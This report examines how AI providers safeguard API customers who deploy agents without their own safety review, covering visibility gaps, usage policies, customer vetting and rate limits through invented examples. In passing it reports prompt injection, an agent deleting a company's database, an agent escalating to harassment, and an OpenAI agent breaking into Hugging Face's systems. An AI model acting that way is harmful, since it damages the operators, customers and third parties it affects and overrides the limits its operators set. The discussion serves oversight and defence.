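# Model provider safeguards for API customers who deploy AI agents without their own review

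## What a safety review checks and what a provider can see

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as writing text. Small teams that build agents seldom run the model themselves. They rent access to it from a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs the model. Their software sends requests to the model and gets answers through an API (application programming interface). The customer who builds or deploys the agent is the operator.

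To safeguard this service, providers publish usage policies, limit access and volume, train their models to avoid harmful actions, search traffic for misuse and, in some cases, monitor for agents that act outside their instructions. A careful operator adds a safety review, which checks, before and during deployment, what the agent may do, how it fails, who can stop it and how to undo the damage. Some operators skip this review and rely mainly on the provider's safeguards. How well those safeguards work depends on what the provider knows about the agent, which is much less than the operator knows.

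### One email from inbox to refund

In an invented example, a five-person equipment-hire shop runs an agent that answers 200 customer emails a day, issues refunds and edits the booking database. Nobody monitors it overnight. At 11.40 one evening, a customer writes that the shop cancelled the floor sander she had hired for Saturday and that she wants her £80 back.

The harness receives the email first. It is the ordinary software around the model, which runs the loop, holds the credentials (the passwords and keys for the mailbox, the payment account and the database) and carries out what the model requests. The harness sends the provider a request containing the shop's standing instructions, the text of the email, and the definitions of four tools. A tool definition only describes the tool. It gives a name such as "issue refund", a sentence on what the tool is for, and the blanks to fill in,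 which here are a booking number and an amount.

The model can reach the database and the bank only through the harness. It answers with a tool call, a request for the harness to do something, in this case look up the customer's booking. The harness runs the query with the shop's database password and sends the result back to the provider, along with everything that came before. The model then answers with a second tool call, to refund £80. The harness passes this to the payment company with the shop's secret key, and the payment company replies "succeeded", which the harness forwards to the model. A third tool call marks the booking as refunded, and a fourth sends the customer a polite note. The fifth answer contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

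Handling this one email took five requests to the provider and four actions while the owner was asleep. If every email took five requests, the shop would send the provider 1,000 requests a day.

### The questions in a review

Anyone reviewing this agent's safety would have to answer six questions, most of them more about the shop than the model.

- Which permissions does the agent hold? The refund tool has a blank for the amount and perhaps no ceiling on it. The database password may open every table, including ones the agent never needs.
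- How does it fail under test? Somebody has to send it awkward mail before the customers do: a refund demand for a booking that does not exist, two customers with the same name, an email with instructions to the agent hidden in it (a prompt injection).
- Which actions need a person's approval first?
- Who watches it, and how soon would they notice something wrong?
- How does someone stop it at three in the morning, and do refunds already in the queue still go out?
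- How does the shop undo the damage? It may have backups of the booking database. Whether anyone has ever restored one is another matter.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and requires a person to approve actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Every reply to a customer is external and cannot be unsent. Read strictly, the rule requires a person to approve all 200 emails a day, so the agent would save the shop little work. The owner will have to choose a threshold for approval, such as the amount refunded, and accept the risk of letting the agent act alone below it.

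Approval is also a weaker check when the approver rushes. An owner who clears forty waiting refunds in five minutes spends under eight seconds on each. The same framework recommends limiting each reviewer's load and recording how long requests wait and how long the reviewer spends on each. It also recommends testing reviewers by adding known-bad cases to the queue and counting how many they catch. The shop could do this with one fake refund request a week.

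### What crosses the API

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) sets out a model of who sees what, for use in tracing a harmful agent to the account behind it. In this model, the provider receives an input for each call, returns an output and ties the pair to an account. The paper assumes that the provider logs these pairs for a limited time, with a timestamp and a session identifier. The operator controls the rest: the agent's objectives, instructions, tools, loop and the machines it runs on. The operator may also rewrite outside content before the AI model receives it. The provider therefore can't observe the agent's external actions, its tools or the environment in which it runs.

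"Tools" needs a gloss here. The provider does receive the tool definitions, and it receives whatever results the harness passes back. It does not receive the code behind a tool or the account that the tool opens. Set against the review questions, the division for the hire shop looks like this:

| Review question | What reaches the provider | What stays with the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The name, description and blanks of each tool | What the payment key and the database password really allow |
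| Failure under test | Test requests, which may look just like real ones | Which tests the shop ran and what it counted as a failure |
| Approval | Any approval rule in the agent's instructions | Whether the harness enforces the rule, and whether the approver reads |
| Watching | At most a mention in the instructions | Who gets an alert, and when they look at it |
| Stopping | Requests under the shop's account, which the provider can refuse | The shop's own off switch, and refunds already in the queue |
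| Undoing | The text of tool results | Backups, and whether they restore |

The gap in the first row is the most likely to surprise an operator. A tool called "update booking" may use a password that also allows deleting the whole database, and the tool's description would not show this. PocketOS, a small software company, learned how much access a credential gave when an agent deleted the company's database.

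Tool results are also weak evidence of what happened, since they record only what the harness reported. Suppose the payment company takes too long to reply about the £80 refund. The harness reports a failure, the model tries again, and both refunds go through. The customer receives £160, but the traffic shows one failed refund and one successful one. Or suppose the code behind "update booking" has a bug and marks all of Saturday's hires as refunded before it returns "ok". Someone who reads only the conversation would think the agent had done its job.

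Even the part that does cross the API may reach the provider in pieces. Chocron and colleagues assume a session identifier in the provider's log, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the company has no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions of agent activity. Each request in the sander case carries the conversation so far, so the provider could follow that one email. A run of forty unusual refunds to forty customers is harder to follow, because it reaches the provider as separate conversations under one account. The pattern is plain only in the shop's own bank statement.

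People outside the provider have the other half of the evidence. A customer who gets a wrong or abusive email can see the harm but not the model calls that led to it. Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap. It existed even between two AI companies in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face saw the attack and OpenAI separately saw something odd in an evaluation, but the source became clear only after the companies connected their investigations.

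### Misuse and agent accidents

How much a provider can learn from the half it sees depends on whether the harm is misuse or an agent accident. Misuse is harm that the operator or a user intends. For example, the shop's owner could set the agent to send fake invoices, or a customer could forge a cancellation notice to get money out of it. An agent accident is harm that neither of them intended. It can come from the agent's own error, the way someone set it up, or instructions planted in something it read.

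Chocron and colleagues divide harm in much the same way and give examples of accidents from each of these causes. An agent told to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. A misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's servers. A browsing agent encounters a hidden instruction on a web page and begins to send data out. Somebody intended the harm in the last case, but they count it as unintentional because the operator did not seek it, and this report follows the same rule. Their distinction depends only on intent, so an accident can be worse than a misuse, and the operator may still bear responsibility for it.

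The distinction matters because misuse is more often visible in the text than accidents are. An operator who wants two hundred phishing emails has to get the model to write them, and a classifier, a separate automatic check that labels requests or answers as risky, may detect them. Detection may be harder if the operator disguises the purpose or splits up the work. The shop's double refund contains no such sign of misuse. Some accidents are visible, though. If the lookup gives £80 but the tool call requests £800, an attentive reader of the traffic could catch the mismatch, but a check that looks only for bad intent would miss it.

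### OpenAI's former application review

A provider can learn what the traffic doesn't show by asking the operator, as OpenAI used to do. In the early years of its API, developers had to fill in a Pre-Launch Review Request before putting an application into production. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, further questions or sometimes a refusal. Developers had to supply a short video of each feature running on several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI also asked about the length limits on inputs and outputs, who the users were, and what the developer had done to reduce risk, suggesting measures such as rate limits, content filters, humans in the loop and monitoring.

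Several of these appear in the right-hand column of the table. But the review was thin by the standard of the six questions. It relied largely on the developer's own account, two minutes of video per feature is not much of a test, and OpenAI's suggested precautions included neither backups nor any way to reverse an action. That is understandable, since the applications of the time mostly produced text.

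OpenAI loosened the process in steps. When it ended the waiting list for its API in 2021, it said it expected "to continue streamlining the process for developers" as its safeguards improved. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that on 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval after they applied, as long as they complied with the policies. The lighter registration form still required a short screen recording, and developers could launch at once if they also sent an identifier for each end user. On 9 November, according to the same log, OpenAI dropped registration altogether and said it would monitor for policy violations with a mix of automated and manual methods.

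A post on the company's developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes OpenAI's reason for the change, which it believed would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction". This is quite persuasive as an argument about misuse, because a dishonest developer can lie on a form, while the traffic shows how the application uses the model in practice. The argument is much weaker for accidents. The form's questions about human oversight or a silly input might have prompted an honest developer to think about those problems before launch, and monitoring for policy violations doesn't do that.

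Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI still requires prior approval for some uses, including national security, law enforcement, and services that give third parties direct access to its models. An application does not need approval merely because it uses OpenAI's models, so the hire shop could deploy its agent without anyone at OpenAI having looked at it.

### Oversight in practice

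Without a form in which operators describe how they supervise their agents, a provider has to infer this from API traffic. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026 and had its model Claude classify each one based on the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human seemed to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

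Nobody can confirm these figures from the traffic alone. If the hire shop's instructions state that the owner approves refunds above £100, Claude would probably record a safeguard, whether or not anyone wrote the code that enforces it. Claude might also count the customer's email as human involvement because a person wrote it. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's work by hand, they found that it was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved. But it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, because a transcript can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

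Claude can also underestimate oversight. If the harness held each refund until the owner had looked at it, the model's side of the conversation could be the same as it would be without that check, and Claude would miss it. The "upper bound" therefore applies only to what the transcripts contain, and real oversight could be higher or lower. Claude also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security evaluations, and it cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

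Anthropic counted tool calls, so a coding agent that edits a file a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as an agent that acts once. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and customer service no more than a few percent. The 80% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many operators have a safeguard. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, which still represents about 8,000 actions in the sample, applies even less well to individual deployments. Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and in the sander case one tool call in four sent such an email, about thirty times the sample average.

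Anthropic also concludes that good oversight depends on being in a position to intervene and does not require approval of every action. Its evidence comes from Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it can follow whole sessions. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. This looks like a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. But these users are mostly programmers at their screens, whereas nobody is at the hire shop after closing time to interrupt its agent. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review. On the public API, human involvement seemed to fall from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

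Survey respondents can describe what the traffic does not show. Pan and colleagues, in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. According to the summary of their results in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. The hire shop's agent takes four actions per email, so by step count it would look like one of these cautious designs, but no person intervenes at the end.

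In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review the riskier ones, 24% kept a person in the loop for most tasks, and 13% ran agents with full autonomy. Only 11% automatically blocked an agent's action when it exceeded its scope. In the past year, 82% had discovered agents they did not know they had, which casts some doubt on their other answers. Token Security commissioned the survey, which covered 418 IT and security professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. It therefore leaves out businesses too small to have such staff.

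There seems to be no sound 2026 survey of whether firms of that size review their agents. Official statistics cover only AI use in general, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts at 17% to 20% of American businesses. The closest is an Australian government survey of at least 400 small and medium firms a month, weighted to match the country's businesses. In that survey, about half of the firms using AI check its outputs before they affect customers, Saadeldin (2026) reports in *AI adoption insights*. The question, as worded in the National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption*, covers AI systems of any kind, so a firm that reads over a chatbot's draft before posting it would count. Saadeldin describes agents as still largely untapped among these firms.

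Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, asked business leaders about AI agents. TechInformed's *SMBs test AI agents before ROI is proven, Upwork finds* reports that, of 195 leaders of firms with 10 to 99 employees, 62% were very or extremely confident about handing agents high-stakes tasks. A leader could have that confidence whether or not they had tested anything.

The firms most like the hire shop are in an OECD survey, *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), which covered 2,018 small and medium firms in twelve countries. Two thirds of the firms are in Japan, and the sample is not representative. About 3.6% of the AI users, roughly 45 firms, deploy agents, mainly for multi-step work such as managing bookings and invoices. The survey has no published figure on reviews of those agents, but in the wider sample only 13% of firms regularly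 review which staff have access to their systems, and 7% have an outside expert assess their security at least once a year. A firm that has never checked which employees can open its booking database probably hasn't checked what its agent can do there either.

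## What usage policies require of an operator's agent

Since OpenAI dropped its application form, the main thing a provider gives an operator before launch has been a usage policy. It lists what customers may not do with a model and what they must do for risky uses. The operator reads it, works out which parts apply and launches the agent.

Of the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on when a person must check the model's work. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. That date appears on a copy captured in October by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, and in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary on the changes by the law firm Marks & Clerk.

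Anthropic's usage policy covers everyone who sends input to its models, including operators on the API and the end users of their products. Marks & Clerk point out that what visitors type into a public chatbot may therefore put the company that runs it at risk. They suggest that such companies check whether their terms of use cover this.

### The three layers of Anthropic's policy

The Universal Usage Standards apply to every user and every use. They ban weapons development, malware, fraud, child abuse, covert surveillance, election interference and much else under fifteen headings. Most of these bans have little bearing on honest businesses, but a few can affect them. Users may not send spam, convince people that they are dealing with a human when they are not, or rate individuals for trustworthiness without notification or consent.

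The High-risk Use Case Requirements apply only to particular uses, such as screening tenants or moving machinery near people, where a mistake could harm somebody's health or make them lose their home, money or job.

Anthropic's Additional Use Case Guidelines cover four situations, whether or not they are high-risk: public-facing chatbots and agents, products for minors, agents in general, and software listed in Anthropic's directories. These guidelines are mandatory, despite their name. An agent that talks directly to outside users must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface.

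The general rule for agents requires them to comply with the rest of the policy. It makes users "responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" do so, including when the agents act "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". An operator therefore can't excuse a violation by saying that the agent chose the action. But the rule requires no extra precautions, and it doesn't cover actions that the rest of the policy doesn't ban, however damaging they are.

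Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help-centre article, illustrates the rule under four headings: surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content such as phishing sites, scaled abuse such as rigging polls, and unauthorised access to systems. Nearly all the examples are of misuse. The ban on overwhelming servers specifies traffic sent "to disrupt services", which wouldn't obviously cover a misconfigured price-monitoring agent. The example closest to an accident at the hire shop is a ban on unauthorised financial transactions, which might, if read broadly, include a refund the owner never meant to allow. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) introduced the article as a supplement to the policy, so an operator can't treat its examples as a complete list.

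### Advice and decisions that need a qualified person

Anthropic defines a High-risk AI Recommendation as a recommendation in any of eleven areas. A qualified person must meaningfully review it before anyone uses it to implement a decision or delivers it as advice to an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate it, and any licence the law requires for the underlying work. The reviewer remains responsible for whether the result is accurate and appropriate.

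The operator must also make sure the affected person clearly knows that AI produced the advice or contributed to the decision. The notice doesn't have to name Anthropic or Claude.

| Area | What brings an agent under the rule |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights, liability or a specific legal matter; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosing, recommending or adjusting treatment, interpreting someone's symptoms or test results |
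| Finance | Recommending specific investments to someone; advising on their taxes or preparing their return |
| Credit | Approving, refusing, setting or cutting a loan or credit line; scoring creditworthiness for those decisions |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, deciding claims or coverage, cancelling or declining to renew |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking rental or purchase applications; ending tenancies, eviction, foreclosure |
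| Employment | Screening, hiring, promotion, shifts, pay, evaluation, discipline, dismissal |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, grading decisive exams, professional licences, misconduct findings |
| Healthcare access | Triage or waiting-list priority; eligibility for treatment or care |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for, or the amount of, benefits, assistance or essential services |
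| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative or arbitral matters; immigration, asylum, citizenship |

Decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice are missing from the table because the universal standards ban them outright.

The requirements exclude a good deal of everyday work, such as giving general information, explaining a decision that a qualified person has already made, and internal drafting and research that isn't the final recommendation. They don't apply when the agent carries out a person's decision, or applies a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual. They also exclude business operations that involve no advice or decision about a specific individual.

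Where the law permits, four kinds of wholly favourable decision can go ahead without review: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval or a reduced amount doesn't count as wholly favourable.

In 2025 Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to outputs that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation, so they now cover software that ranks job applicants for a hiring manager, even if no applicant sees the ranking.

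### Controls on physical equipment

Anthropic also added controls for models that take physical actions autonomously, according to the company's statement in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*. They apply when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and can do any of the following:

- move through space where people may be present
- apply force that could injure someone
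- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body
- control safety systems such as alarms and emergency shutoffs
- run industrial processes where a fault could injure people.

A qualified individual must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any limits needed for safety, such as those on speed, force or temperature, so instructing the model to go slowly is not enough.

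Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. The exemptions also cover systems that only monitor equipment, automated laboratories that handle harmless materials inside enclosed instruments, and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out.

### OpenAI and Google on unsupervised actions

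OpenAI addresses the same problem in a single list item, which bars customers from using its services for "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". A year earlier, OpenAI used the word "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording suits agents better because it covers any step, such as making a payment or filing a form, that materially affects someone's rights, safety, essential services or "other consequential interests".

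OpenAI lists twelve areas as examples, most of which overlap with Anthropic's. This makes its rule potentially broader than Anthropic's but harder to apply, because an operator has to judge what counts as a consequential interest. The policy doesn't define who may do the review or require the operator to tell the affected person about the AI. A separate rule requires a licensed professional to be involved in tailored advice that needs a licence.

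OpenAI has stricter guidelines for people who use its own ready-made agent. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) tells them not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions at all. These guidelines don't cover agents that operators build on the API.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" in high-risk domains, such as employment, finance and housing. This is the loosest of the three rules. It covers only detrimental decisions, so an agent could approve a tenant without supervision. It also requires only "supervision", which is weaker than "review". Someone who monitors decisions and occasionally intervenes might satisfy Google's rule, whereas Anthropic requires review before a decision takes effect. The policy binds API developers through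 the terms they accept, such as Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024).

### Testing, permissions and backups

All three providers require human approval or supervision for a limited set of uses. For an agent that acts only through software, none of their usage policies requires or recommends testing before launch, narrow permissions or backups, which a safety review would also cover.

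Anthropic comes closest to asking for a safety review in its advice to people who connect its models to hardware. It says they should assess what could happen if something goes wrong, how badly it could affect people, and how much control they keep over the model, including under prompt injection. The hire shop would benefit from assessing the same things, but the advice isn't addressed to the shop because its agent controls no hardware.

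Providers also publish separate guidance for developers, which can recommend good practice without making it a condition of access. OpenAI's policy refers to its own guidance. Some contract terms mention permissions, but only to assign responsibility for them. An archived version of the terms for the Business Edition of Google's *Gemini Enterprise*, a workplace product separate from the API, makes the customer solely responsible for configuring agents, authorising their access to data and systems, and supervising them, but does not define excessive access.

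This gap is easier to understand because usage policies mainly restrict harm to other people, and a shop that loses its own bookings mainly harms itself.

### The hire shop's agent

Anthropic's policy requires the hire shop to disclose that its agent is an AI. The minimum is a notice at the start of a chat session or in the product's interface, which suits chat windows better than email. For email, a line at the top of each reply should be enough.

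Ordinary refunds are not on the high-risk list, where "finance" means investments and taxes and "credit" means lending. But some of the 200 daily emails could fall into a listed area. If a customer asks whether the law entitles her to her deposit back, the agent's answer may be advice on her legal rights. If a self-employed builder with a trade account misses a payment, the agent might lower his credit limit. If the shop sells insurance against damage, a qualified person has to review any decision to refuse a claim for a broken sander, but not a decision to pay it in full. The owner would need to keep emails like these away from the agent or hold its answers for review.

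Suppose the owner does all of this. At two in the morning, a customer asks the shop to remove a duplicate booking. The agent calls a deletion tool but leaves the booking number blank. The tool treats a blank as "all", and its database login allows that, so it deletes every booking, and the shop has no backup.

The shop may still have complied with the policy. Anthropic's rules on computer systems concern unauthorised access and attacks, and the owner gave the agent the password. OpenAI bans the destruction of "another's system or property", but this database belonged to the shop. If losing customers' records broke a data-protection law, the general ban on illegal activity would apply. Even then, the duty to protect the records would come from the law, and the policy would only give the provider a reason to act afterwards.

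### A tenant-screening agent

A hypothetical letting agency has an agent that reads forty applications for a flat, ranks them and emails the refusals. Ranking rental applications is on Anthropic's list of uses with extra requirements, so someone with experience of lettings must review the ranking, and be able to change it, before the agency acts on it. The agency must also tell all forty applicants that it used AI.

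If the reviewer opens only the top five applications for the flat, the agent alone rejects the other thirty-five, and it would be hard to call that a meaningful review. The successful application needs reviewing too, because housing isn't among the four exceptions for favourable decisions.

A fixed test, such as an annual income of at least thirty times the monthly rent, would fall outside the requirements as long as the model exercised no judgement. If the model has to decide whether a freelancer's irregular earnings count as income, it is judging an individual. A "reliability score" drawn from applicants' social media would raise a separate problem, because Anthropic bans such ratings without notification or consent. OpenAI bans evaluating people on their social behaviour or personal traits and lists no exception for consent.

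The universal standards also ban discrimination based on protected attributes such as race or disability, but they don't require the agency to test its agent for discrimination before deploying it.

### An agent driving a warehouse lift

In another hypothetical case, an agent moves a goods lift between warehouse floors while staff load and unload it. The lift could crush someone, so Anthropic's controls on equipment apply unless a qualified person reviews each command first.

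A trained supervisor must be able to observe the lift and stop it. The policy doesn't specify where this person must be, so a camera and a remote stop button might be enough. If the internet connection fails while the lift is between floors, the lift has to stop or hold a safe state. Its own controller must cap the speed and the load, so that a mistaken command from the model can't make it go three times too fast. The warehouse could not leave the lift running overnight with nobody able to intervene, the way the hire shop leaves its email agent.

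Anthropic's usage policy does not require users to comply with the company's Model Hardware Standard, although Marks & Clerk write that they must. The standard specifies how agents operate physical devices and gives an agent a reference file with a device's characteristics and safety limits. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* is open only to a first group of research labs and advanced manufacturers.

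Anthropic acknowledges that Claude still needs expert oversight, because it has learned about the physical world through text and images. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech, for example, had to help Claude recognise that errors caused by foam in protein samples were physical failures and not software bugs.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists a contractual ban on safety-critical applications of Google's robotics models.

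The duties on the three agents would vary with the provider:

| Agent | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire shop | AI disclosure; qualified review if an email strays into a listed area | Human review if a refund or charge counts as high-stakes | Probably only the general prohibitions |
| Tenant screening | Qualified review of the ranking and each outcome; AI disclosure | Human review of steps that materially affect applicants | Human supervision of refusals |
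| Warehouse lift | A person able to stop it, a safe state and independent limits | Human review of actions that materially affect safety | No specific duty in the usage policy; API terms restrict robotics models |

### How a provider would learn of a missing reviewer

If the letting agency sends its refusals without any review, its traffic could look the same as that of an agency that reviews every application, because the review happens outside the API.

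Some traffic would look suspicious, such as instructions to send refusals immediately or forty confirmations that each arrive a second after the model requests an email. Even this traffic could be misleading if the harness reports an email as "sent" when it has only queued it for review.

Routine checks may not help much either. Google uses automated classifiers to look for violations on some of its cloud models, and it may then log suspicious prompts for people to examine. An ordinary tenancy application contains nothing suspicious, whether or not a person reads the result. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, scams and surveillance. Missing human review isn't one of them, but the report concerns malicious use, so Anthropic may have dealt with missing reviewers elsewhere.

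Anthropic seems more likely to find out through a complaint from a refused applicant, a former employee or a journalist, since it accepts reports of harmful or inaccurate outputs. But the agency's notice doesn't have to name the provider, so an applicant who knows that AI ranked the applications may not know where to complain. The policy also doesn't require the agency to keep records of its reviews, so if Anthropic asked for proof, the agency might only be able to say that it had done them.

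### Notice and grounds for cutting access

A rule can change what an honest operator does even if the provider can seldom check compliance. A letting agent who reads the entry on housing before launch learns that even a ranking needs a reviewer with the power to overturn it. Anthropic also emails customers when it changes the policy, which makes it harder for an agency to claim later that it didn't know. This kind of notice works best for uses on the high-risk list, but the hire shop's owner would not learn from the policy that the database needs a backup.

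The policy also lets Anthropic warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate that customer's access, without waiting for proof of harm or a court's decision. Publishing the rule makes this fairer to the operator, who had a chance to comply. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers violations of several sets of terms, so it doesn't show how often a missing reviewer was the reason.

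Marks & Clerk welcome this sort of self-regulation but question whether contractual terms are a sufficient remedy, and whether Anthropic will act against businesses that don't enforce the policy on their own users. If Anthropic cut off the letting agency, the agency's agent could no longer refuse applicants through Claude, but this would not reopen the refusals already sent, and the agency could connect the same harness to another provider's model.

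## Limits on access, volume and tools

Providers have some interest in knowing who opens an account, because a customer who has been cut off could otherwise return under another name. They also reserve certain capabilities for vetted customers, cap how much anyone can use, and control some of the tools that an agent works with. An operator meets these controls in roughly that order.

### Opening an account

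An operator can start building on Claude as soon as it creates an account. Anthropic tells academic researchers that they don't need to contact the company first.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for "a few use cases". A customer may have to complete one when trying to use certain capabilities or during routine checks of the platform. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic uses this information only to confirm the customer's identity.

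OpenAI runs similar checks before it gives access to certain products, features and models. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may compare a business's details with official registration or tax records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which should make it harder for someone with a banned account to start again. But a customer who fails the check keeps their existing access, so the check protects the extra features more than the API as a whole.

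OpenAI may also ask a business about its activities or "intended use of OpenAI". This is the closest any of these checks comes to a question about the agent. The hire shop could truthfully answer "replying to customer emails" without disclosing the refund ceiling or the database password.

Google asks new customers for the least information. To open a paid account for its Gemini models, a customer selects a country, enters contact details and a payment method, and usually prepays at least $10, according to Google's *Billing*. These steps don't require an identity document or a description of the agent.

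Checks like these can stop a fraudster with an invented company, but the hire shop's owner has a passport and a registered business and would pass all of them.

They also cover only the operator. The provider doesn't know the customer who wrote about the floor sander, and the shop may have only an email address for them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that operators make their users register and log in. It also recommends sending a safety identifier with each request, a stable code that lets OpenAI tell one end user from another. Neither is compulsory, although in 2022 OpenAI required a similar identifier from operators who wanted to launch without waiting for approval.

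### Vetting for security and biology work

Providers ask far more of customers who want fewer restrictions on security work. Anyone can use Claude to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts, but Anthropic's automatic safeguards may block requests to analyse malware or prove that a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers approved customers three levels of relaxed safeguards.

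| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

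Applicants verify their identity and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, they must also attest to background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, and provide evidence that they do this work for a living. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference.

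The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed several factors that can count against an applicant: the nature of its work, whether Anthropic can confirm who it is, the legal environment it operates in, and whom its work ultimately serves. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

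Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude's relaxed settings for its clients must apply separately for each service. The firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, but doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. The application questions resemble those on the form OpenAI dropped in 2022, so a provider can evidently still ask them when it thinks the risk is high enough.

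OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has two levels. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red is for authorised attacks and controlled vulnerability research, and individuals can't apply for it. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the account they will use. Approval takes effect only once an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular people or projects. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. OpenAI doesn't allow customers to build Daybreak into anything their own customers use.

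OpenAI similarly asks life-science applicants about their organisation and proposed uses, to separate credible researchers from people "without a legitimate scientific need". According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is generally available, while Claude Mythos, with safeguards adapted to security and life-science work, is open only to vetted customers.

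Providers single out these fields because of how much harm one customer could do. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The victims might have no connection with OpenAI or its customer. Using the same exploit is ordinary work for a tester with a contract but a crime for someone without one, so it makes sense to ask who the customer is and who authorised the job.

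Those questions would reveal much less about the hire shop, which is probably why nobody asks them. Its agent needs no unusual capability to issue a refund. The danger comes from how the shop set up the agent, which even an honest owner can do badly. Examining every such agent would also bring back the queue that OpenAI abolished.

Anthropic's requirements don't include a test of the customer's agent, so a penetration-testing firm could meet them and then run an agent that deletes a client's files by mistake. The network controls might contain some accidents of this kind, but Anthropic requires them mainly to secure a powerful model.

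### Requests, tokens and tiers

Rate and spending limits apply to every operator, vetted or not. Providers mainly measure use by requests per minute, which is how often the harness calls the model, and tokens per minute, which is how much text passes through. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. If the harness exceeds the limit on either measure, the API returns an error and the harness has to wait before trying again.

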